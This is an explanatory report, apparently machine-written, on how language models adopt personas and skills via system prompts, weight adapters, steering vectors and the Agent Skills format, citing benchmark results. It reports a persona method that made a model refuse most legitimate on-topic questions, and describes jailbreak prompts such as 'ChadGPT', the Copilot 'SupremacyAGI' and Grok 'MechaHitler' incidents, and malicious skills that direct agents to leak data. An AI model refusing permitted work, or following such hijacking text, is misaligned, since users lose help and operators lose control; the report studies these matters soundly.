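# How language models switch personas and load skills: prompts, weight sets and activation vectors

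## What can be changed in a language model, and what "quickly" means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The same model can answer as a polite assistant, a pirate or a tax adviser, and can succeed at a task it failed a minute earlier, without being retrained from scratch. People can make such changes in three places: the text the model reads, the numbers it computes with, and the intermediate results of the computation. People call all three methods quick, but often mean different things by the word.

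### How a request becomes an answer

To process the request "What's the capital of France?", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose files anyone can download, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the question mark can include information from "capital" and "France". The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

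Both parts add their result to the vector and leave what was there in place. Hence the name "residual stream" for the running vector, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), one layer is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Here "Paris" and "The" will come out near the top. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

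The matrices used in this computation are the weights. Training sets their values, which are then the same for every request. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the matrices produce as they process a particular text. The software discards nearly all of them once it has the next token.

Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from every earlier position, and uses the results to mix the "values" at those positions. Later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so the keys and values there never change, and the software stores them in a key-value cache. In the first phase, called prefill, it fills the cache with the keys and values for the whole prompt. Prefill ends when the first token of the answer appears, and after that the software adds the keys and values for one token at a time.

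The cache is large. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) gives its size per token as layers × 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 32 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB, the figure in *Range* (2026), a paper on storing such caches. A persona description of 500 tokens would therefore take up about 62 MiB. But *Range* points out that two requests that open with the same text produce the same keys and values for the shared part, so a server that has kept them can skip prefill for that part. A long description at the start of every request therefore needs to be processed in full only once, as long as the model's weights don't change.

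A model's context is all the text it processes before producing the next token, including the conversation so far, the unfinished answer, and usually a system prompt. The system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the conversation, and the model is trained to give it priority.

### Many voices, one default

A base model is one that has only been through pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It continues text without any settled character. Given only the question about France, it may well continue with "What's the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common in its training data. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* uses this example and then describes the old remedy, which is to label the question as a user's and end the text with an assistant's label. The most likely continuation is then an answer, though no weight has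 changed.

A language model can write in many voices because predicting how a speech or a forum quarrel continues requires some representation of who is talking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly been seeking himself. The base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To produce that continuation, a model needs some representation of David's motives.

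Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, makes one character the model's default. OpenAI showed how in early 2022 with InstructGPT. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained a model on chats written by people, then had 40 contractors rank the model's answers, and used reinforcement learning to push the model toward the answers they preferred. Developers have since added detail to the character, producing the default assistant persona.

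Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think a great deal of the rest survives. In their view, post-training selects and refines one character from a repertoire that pre-training built. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued the line as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and metadata instead of a poem. This suggests that the model does not always take on the assistant character outside a chat.

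Their other experiment suggests the opposite. A user's message says that a coin toss will decide between an innocent sum about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails), and it breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants of the test, the underlying base model typically gave the two about equal odds. So training on the assistant's lines also changed lines that the assistant does not speak, which means that describing the assistant as "one character among many" is incomplete. The three say they are unsure how complete their account is. For most purposes, it is enough to make the weaker claim that the default is one character that training has made very probable, and that the model can still play others.

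### Persona and skill

A persona is the character a model speaks and acts as, including its name, manner, stated views and habits. A skill is a reusable procedure for a kind of task, and a model can receive it as text or as parameters.

A system prompt that reads "You are a tax adviser with twenty years in practice. You are patient and you never guess." gives the model a persona. The persona affects every answer, including the one about France, where the model may now add that geography is outside the firm's work. A prompt can instead give the model a skill by listing the steps for a US tax return: establish the filing status, add up the income on each form, subtract the larger of the standard and the itemized deductions, apply the rate bands, then subtract credits and tax already withheld. These steps don't change the answer about France, and they work just as well with a different persona.

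Personas and skills also fail differently, since a model can stop sounding like an adviser and still calculate correctly, or keep the voice and get the sum wrong. The second case is the one to worry about, because the answer can sound entirely right and be off by two thousand dollars.

Personas and skills overlap. "You never guess" is a character trait, but it is also a step in a procedure (ask for the missing form before going on). And since tax advisers probably write more accurately about tax than the average forum poster, a prompt that makes adviser-like text more probable might improve the calculation without listing any steps. But Marks and colleagues stress that the underlying model's abilities limit what any of its characters can do, so an assistant who miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may still be in character. If the tax rate bands changed after training ended, a written procedure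 can state the new ones, but a patient and experienced persona won't supply them.

### Three places to intervene

Everything above fits into one expression for the probability of an answer:

$$p(y \mid x;\ \theta,\ \Delta h)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ the context, $\theta$ the weights, and $\Delta h$ any change someone makes to the activations while the model runs. Normally $\Delta h$ is zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it, so a change to the context, weights or activations acts again at every token.

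To make a model name the capital of France as a pirate would, one can write "answer as a pirate" into $x$. One can also change $\theta$, for instance with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Or one can leave $x$ and $\theta$ unchanged and add a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations, at a middle layer. All three methods might produce the same answer, "Paris, matey".

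The second and third routes are close relatives. Much of what a layer does is to multiply its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and add a constant vector $b$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write every change to such a step as

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

with multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ that set its strength. The table shows what each kind of change adds to the activation. The last column applies their size formulas to a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096; a real adapter usually covers many matrices.

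| Change | What it adds to the activation | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change to the weights | $m(\Delta W\,h + \Delta b)$ | 16.8 million |
| LoRA adapter of rank 16 | $m\,BA\,h$ | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

$B$ and $A$ are the adapter's two thin matrices, and the rank is the length of their shorter side. In the first two rows, the added term contains $h$, so the effect depends on the text. For example, an adapter can have a large effect on small talk and almost none on computer code. Steering adds the same vector whatever the text.

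The table has no row for prompts. A prompt works through attention, by adding keys and values to the cache that later positions can attend to. This also shifts the model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) analysed that shift and found it strong on some tokens and close to zero on others, a variation that a constant vector cannot reproduce.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put prompts and vectors on a single scale. Let $c$ be a persona and $c'$ everything else the model might enact. By Bayes' rule,

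$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

On this account, examples in the prompt add to the last term, as evidence for the persona. A steering vector shifts the first term on the right, which is the odds before any evidence. The two effects add, so the same push can change a persona's probability a little or a lot, depending on where it starts. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a persona from 1 percent to about 9 percent, or from 50 percent to about 91. A fitted version of this model closely predicted held-out answers from Llama-3.1-8B (a correlation of 0.98). Those were yes-or-no answers to whether Llama would make a given statement, so the result is evidence about which persona is speaking, but hardly about how well it does a task such as preparing a tax return.

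A customer who only sends text to a commercial model controls little besides the context. Changing weights or activations freely requires the model's files, so most published measurements come from open-weight models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. These measurements may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### What a model keeps between calls

Nothing in a conversation carries over from one request to the next unless someone stores it and supplies it again. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the earlier messages each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that the interface is stateless by default and that each request must carry the full conversation. It adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model has no record of its own to check those messages against.

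Services can also store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes conversation objects that can be reused across sessions and devices. When a developer chains a new request to an earlier response, OpenAI still bills all the previous input in the chain as input, which suggests that the model processes it again. A stored key-value cache doesn't give the model a memory either. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a cache that lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost, and each use renews it. After the cache expires, the next request takes longer and costs more, but the model receives exactly the same text.

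Similarly, an adapter affects the model only while a server has it loaded. A steering vector acts directly on the tokens at which a program adds it. It affects later tokens only through the cache and the text it has already influenced.

### Four things that "quick" can mean

The first is the time to prepare a change. Someone can write the pirate sentence in seconds, but making an adapter normally requires a set of examples and a training run, and computing a steering vector usually requires contrasting examples. A change prepared once can serve any number of requests, so people can easily leave the preparation time out of a claim about speed.

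Once a change exists, loading it also takes time, though this may be only milliseconds for a change that took hours to prepare. For a prompt, the loading time is the extra prefill, or almost none if the server still holds the cache. An adapter must be copied into the memory of the processor that runs the model, while a vector is so small that its loading time is negligible.

The third, strength, needs two measurements. Xu and colleagues separate preference, which is how far the model leans toward the target, from utility, which is its ability to answer the request coherently. A glowing restaurant review and a damning one differ in preference but can have equal utility, while a string of happy words with stray numbers in it has lost its utility. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first rose roughly in line with the multiplier $m$ and then levelled off. Utility was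 highest with little or no intervention and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. If a strong intervention makes a model talk like a pirate but leaves it unable to name the capital of France, measuring only the pirate talk would miss the lost utility.

Finally, duration covers how long the effect lasts while the change is in place, and what remains after someone removes it. A persona set by a prompt may fade over a long conversation even though the prompt is still there, which is called persona drift. A persona can also outlast its prompt. If someone deletes the pirate sentence halfway through a chat, the earlier pirate replies stay in the context and still serve as evidence for that persona.

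The rest of this report compares every method on preparation time, loading time, strength and duration. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

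## Assigning a persona with a prompt

ChatGPT's first system prompt began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". According to Understanding AI, OpenAI changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT" in January 2023, giving the character its own name. An operator who writes "You are a pirate" assigns a persona in the same way. The sentence affects the model only as text that it processes, because the software has no separate pirate setting.

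### From the system prompt to the first word

Suppose the system prompt is "You are a pirate" and the user asks for the capital of France. The software puts both texts into a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and adds a final marker to start the assistant's turn. The model receives the result as a single sequence of tokens. During prefill, attention at every position after "pirate" can use the keys and values stored for that word.

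Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced a persona's effect along this route. They gave small models questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and varied one word of the system prompt, as in "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". For questions that a model got right with one persona but wrong with another, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failing run and measured how much the right answer's score recovered.

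In Llama-3.2-1B, the copies that helped most came from the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. In the first layer, a copy at the position of the persona word alone helped almost as much as copies at every position. This suggests that the early layers turn the word into a richer representation of the character, and that attention in the middle layers carries it to the positions where the model computes its answer. On average, though, unflattering adjectives lowered the probability of the right answer by only 0.0027 compared with flattering ones.

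*Steering at the Source* (2026) found similar evidence in larger models. The direction that represents a persona in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, then sharply after the attention part of one layer (layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B).

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, by then, attention has already mixed information from the whole prompt into that position. The persona can therefore affect even the first token, which might be "Arr". Assigning a persona this way only requires writing a sentence, but the persona can fade over a long conversation.

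### Why the system prompt outranks the user

The system prompt's tokens pass through the same layers as the user's, with no special channel. The system prompt takes priority because, during post-training, developers reward answers that follow it when it conflicts with the user's text. The model learns to treat the markers around the system prompt as a cue to follow it.

The priority of the system prompt differs between models, as we would expect if training creates it. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compares the same personas placed in the system prompt and in the user's message. In Llama, which Meta tuned heavily for system prompts, personas helped more and did less damage when they were in the system prompt. In Qwen and Mixtral, the position made little difference.

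They also tested what happens when a user proposes a rival character. One of their 79 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model to break its rules, told Qwen2.5-7B to play "ChadGPT, free of all restrictions". The model complied when it had no persona but refused when a system prompt described a "safety monitor". Across all 79 prompts, that description raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent, an increase of 14 prompts.

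Because the priority is only a learned tendency, a user's text can sometimes overcome it. In February 2024, according to Understanding AI, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. Microsoft had not given it that name, but the chatbot adopted it and told users to kneel. Microsoft patched the problem within days.

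### The persona in the formatting

A chat template helps set a persona even when no sentence in it describes one. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight open base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with their post-trained "instruct" versions, which were run both with their templates and on plain text. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by asking what it feels like to be that model. Each model answered each prompt ten times per condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or the language of experience ("I feel").

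| Condition | Disclaimers | "I feel" language |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The template raised disclaimers and lowered "I feel" language in all eight models without changing their weights. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings with the template but described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it. Post-training alone raised disclaimers by 24 points, and the template added another 17.

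*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. On plain text, a post-trained model still referred to itself as an AI three to four times as often as its base version, but the stricter pattern of self-description appeared only inside the chat format. The paper concludes that training installs the behaviour and the format controls whether it appears. It also notes that plain text is rare in chat training, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar input. The same difficulty applies to Maczan's results.

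Maczan's study has one author and uses only ten prompts about the self. The judge is a smaller worry, because disclaimers are easy to spot and its labels matched Maczan's own on all 87 answers that Maczan labeled. Anyone who treats a model's statement about its feelings as evidence has to explain why a few formatting tokens can reverse it.

### Does an expert persona make the answer better?

By June 2023, a popular Reddit guide to ChatGPT was recommending prompts that begin with "Act as a" and name a role (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025, *Principled Personas*). People hoped that a model playing an expert would answer like one.

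Hu and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their personas ranged from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with the label and 66.3 percent with the long description. The researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

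The scoring method suggests another explanation for the falls in accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, without having it write an answer. With personas matched to the subject, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68.4 to 46.3 percent overall, and from 77.3 to 21.8 percent in the social sciences, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The persona for the social science questions only described a helpful assistant. That description is very unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of sociology, so it probably interfered with how the model chose among the letters. Some of the smaller falls may have the same cause.

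The damage also appeared in written answers, so not all of it can come from answer letters. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. When prompted to act as a mathematician, it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, when there is only one. Its average score on ten maths questions fell from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10 with the persona.

Those questions come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open questions in eight categories, and another language model graded the answers. In the main comparison, long personas raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science (0.60), reasoning (0.40), writing and role-play, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. Each category has only ten questions, though, and the writing gain looks doubtful across models. With matched personas, the writing score went from 7.20 to 7.30 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 7.35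 to 7.20 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.05 to 7.45 in Mistral-7B, with a margin of error of around half a point.

The safety results are firmer. With the safety persona, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 60.3 to 67.3 percent in Qwen, from 52.9 to 62.0 percent in Llama and from 85.5 to 87.4 percent in Mistral. These tests don't show whether the persona also refuses harmless requests. Later training had undone the safety training of two reasoning models, which refused almost nothing under any persona.

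Luz de Araujo and colleagues got a more favourable result on accuracy. They tested nine open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result. When it played experts in a focused field such as ancient history, it did better on 37 percent of tasks and significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on 11 percent when it played experts in a very narrow field.

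Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't be the whole reason they disagree. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line personas and took the answer from what the model wrote, which avoids the problem with letter probabilities. They also found that details with no bearing on the task could matter a great deal. They gave models a name or a favourite colour and scored each group by its worst member:

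$$\text{Robustness} = \min_{p}\,\big[M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)\big]$$

Here $M(p,T)$ is accuracy on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ means no persona. Ideally the result is zero, but in the worst case it was almost 30 points below. Because the formula takes the minimum, it measures the risk from an unlucky detail and is not a good guide to the typical drop in accuracy. Still, people who give a chatbot a name do not expect the name to put its arithmetic at risk.

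These experiments used open models, most of them released in 2024. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, made a copy of each without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences". The persona was in the user's message. A language model graded the depth of expertise, and ordinary software checked the constraints.

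Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 percentage points of the scale in four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one pair of requests about detecting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, adding "as a data scientist" changed the answer from a generic prediction pipeline to one with a warning against aggressive fluids for brain injuries. Strict compliance with the constraints fell in every model, by 17 points in Claude and by 30 in Llama-3.3-70B. Longer answers did not explain the fall, which was largest for constraints on content and smaller for those on outer structure.

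This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that personas improve formatting because the two studies score formatting differently. A grader on MT-Bench rewards an answer that looks well organised, while Ji and colleagues' software rejects a ninth sentence, however good. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which covers 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, also found small overall differences but clear changes in manner. Personas made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. The case for an expert persona is weak when a question has one right answer, and a strict output format is a reason to leave the persona out.

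### Turning the strength of a prompt up and down

A persona can also be too weak. Ask a model that is playing a six-year-old for the melting point of iron, and it may well answer 1,538 degrees Celsius. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, treat this as the pull of the default assistant persona and counter it with arithmetic on the model's predictions. For each token, they run the model once with the persona's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run yields a list of scores for all possible next tokens, $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$. They then sample from

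$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary prompting, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever the persona changed. Since scores are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the same rule for a token $t$ is

$$p_\alpha(t) \propto p_{\text{sys}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{sys}}(t)}{p_{\text{def}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

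Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child persona gives a probability of 60 percent to a token that begins the exact figure and 30 percent to "Really", as in "Really, really hot". The default prompt gives them 90 and 1 percent. Under ordinary prompting with the child persona, the exact figure is twice as likely as "Really". With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 for the exact figure and 0.3 × 0.3/0.01 = 9 for "Really", which makes "Really" more than 22 times as likely.

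Dong and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions followed (IFEval, strict) | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Off-topic questions refused by a specialist persona | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| On-topic questions accepted by the same persona | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
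| Maths accuracy as a weak student (lower is better) | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Maths accuracy as a strong student | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |

Strict instruction-following improved in all five models at $\alpha = 1$, by 1.1 to 8.5 points, with Llama gaining by far the most. The change was more striking when Qwen-2.5-14B was told to play a struggling student, as the share of school maths problems it solved fell from 91 percent to 11 percent at $\alpha = 2$.

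In this comparison, the specialist persona's acceptance of on-topic questions fell in every model as $\alpha$ increased, although Dong and colleagues write that it stays stable or rises. At $\alpha = 2$, Llama refused more than half of the on-topic questions, such as medical questions put to a medical assistant. The researchers got a better result when they replaced the default prompt with one describing the fault to be avoided, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. With that replacement and $\alpha = 3$, Llama accepted 96.2 percent of on-topic questions and refused 62.8 percent of off-topic ones. But it refused fewer than 5 percent of off-topic questions that were disguised to get past it.

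The method needs no training, and an operator can change $\alpha$ from one request to the next. But it roughly doubles the computation and requires the scores for all candidate tokens, so a customer who receives only text can't use it. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 added outdated instructions to the text that governed how Grok handled users' posts. Grok soon began posting extremist replies and calling itself "MechaHitler".

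Dataconomy reported that the instructions xAI blamed included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Telling a model to reflect a post's tone lets whoever wrote the post influence the persona, so an extremist post pushes the model to reply as an extremist would.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub. It also deleted the offensive replies, according to Wccftech, and restored the account on Saturday 12 July. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, removing the text was enough to stop it from affecting new replies, and the model's weights did not need repair.

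xAI's account of its own failure may be incomplete. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had separately changed the system prompt so that Grok would assume media viewpoints were biased. Musk attributed the failure to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations could all be partly true, and xAI's statement does not establish how much each instruction contributed.

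A week later, xAI edited a system prompt again because the newer Grok 4 would search X for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought about a controversial subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates the change to 15 July.

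## Giving a model a skill as text

A prompt can give a model a skill as well as a persona. It may state a procedure or only show examples of it. Either way, the model can follow the procedure immediately, with no change to its weights.

### Learning from the context

A model given the lines "3 → 7", "5 → 11" and "6 → 13", then "10 →", will very likely continue with 21, even though the prompt never says to double the number and add one. Attention at the last position brings in information from the earlier lines, and pre-training has rewarded the model for continuing many kinds of patterns. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is a slightly misleading name because the weights don't change and the model won't apply the rule in a new chat.

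The Bayesian account that Bigelow and colleagues applied to personas also suggests how examples of a procedure add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the right rule, and that each example is four times as likely under that rule as under its rivals. After $n$ examples the odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{rule}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(\text{rivals}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{1}{1000}\times 4^{n}$$

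The odds pass 1 to 1 at the fifth example and reach about 66 to 1 at the eighth. One sentence that states the rule may raise them as much as all eight examples. (Researchers can also add an internal vector that represents the task, with no examples in the prompt.) But if the model initially gives the rule zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

Listing the steps for preparing a tax return takes far less text than showing a model enough finished returns to infer them. That is why most skills people now write for models are instructions.

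### The Agent Skills format

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. Developers call this software a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples.

An agent for office work might need hundreds of procedures, but most tasks would use only one or two. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) introduced a format that keeps unused procedures out of the context. Anthropic made it an open standard that December. A skill in this format is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which starts with a name and description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents.

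Anthropic illustrates the format with a skill for PDF files. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a tax form:

1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts this at about 100 tokens per skill. The description tells the model what the skill does and when to use it, for instance when a user mentions PDFs or forms.
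2. The request matches the description, so the model writes a command to read SKILL.md. The harness returns the whole file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
3. SKILL.md mentions a second file, forms.md, with instructions for filling in forms. The model reads that too. If the user had only wanted a summary of the PDF, the second file would have stayed on disk.
4. The skill includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. The model runs it and receives the list, without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

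With 50 skills of 2,000 tokens each, the descriptions take up about 5,000 tokens, while the full texts would take up 100,000. However, the model has to decide from a description alone whether a skill is worth opening. Installing a skill also requires trusting its author. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to leak data, and advises people to read the files before using a skill from a less trusted source.

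### How much a good skill helps

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same agents perform on the same tasks with and without skills. The current version has 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, using models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each task three times per condition. Ordinary test programs, rather than another language model, checked whether each run succeeded.

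Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, though by anything from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 (GLM 5.1). The gains also varied by field:

| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
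| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help least where pre-training already covered the procedures well, as it did for programming. One of the largest gains was on a task to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and 1.9 percent of runs succeeded. With a skill that gave the method the US Geological Survey uses (a log-Pearson type III distribution) and the function calls for it, 68.5 percent succeeded. The models could already write code and call a statistics library, but they lacked the knowledge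 of which method the task required.

The average is a poor guide to how an arbitrary skill will affect an arbitrary task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers took their skills from the top quarter by quality. The comparison also didn't control for length, so some of the gain could come from having more text. *SkillCenter* (2026) did control for length, by giving agents three irrelevant skills of the same length. Skills picked by keyword search never beat the irrelevant ones. The right skill made a decisive difference only when it contained conventions that the model could not have known otherwise.

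In SkillsBench, long skills helped less than shorter ones. Tasks with compact instructions gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length instructions gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. Each group contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

### When skills do harm

In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be due to chance. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, reports that in the benchmark's first version, 16 of 84 tasks got worse, one of them by 39.3 points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tests single skills on software projects, found effects from +17.7 to −17.0 points. The harmful skills led agents to copy the skill's templates against the task's explicit instructions.

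Li and colleagues found similar patterns in the records of failed runs. In some, the skill prescribed a heavy optimization method where a simple one would have worked. In others, it replaced a better approach the model would have used by default, or required a tool the model couldn't debug.

Models also did worse with skills they had written themselves. When one agent wrote the skills and a fresh agent was given them, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. This doesn't show that the skills were bad, because in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never looked at them.

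### Choosing the right skill

SkillsBench tasks come with skills written for that kind of work. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the tasks too easy. For a task about finding flood days at river gauges, the three skills supplied the right data service, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting days, which together come close to a full solution. The researchers took 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the conditions more realistic step by step, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

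| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must load the task's own skills | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| The agent decides whether to load them | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Distracting skills are added | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| The agent searches the collection, with the task's own skills in it | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| The agent searches the collection without them | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

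Claude's gain shrinks from 20 points to 3, and Qwen's disappears. Even when the right skills were installed with no competing ones, Claude loaded all of them in only 49 percent of runs.

Skills help less when a model has to search for them, partly because the search can pick the wrong one. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) ranked skills by how closely their descriptions matched a task. The right skill came first 84.1 percent of the time among 100 randomly chosen skills, but only 53.4 percent of the time among 100 similar ones. So a company that installs a dozen overlapping skills for tax work may be worse off than if it had installed a single good one.

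Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent attempt the task, then rewrite the skills it had found into a set that suited the task. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1 to 48.2 percent when the search could find the task's own skills, but didn't improve when those skills were unavailable. Rewriting seems to need good skills to start from. The method also gives the agent a practice attempt at every task, which takes a lot of extra compute and may explain some of the gain.

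### Following the skill

To use a skill, a model must open the right file and then follow its instructions. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately on 177 tasks with 79 public skills. They scored only requirements that a strong model would not meet without reading the skill.

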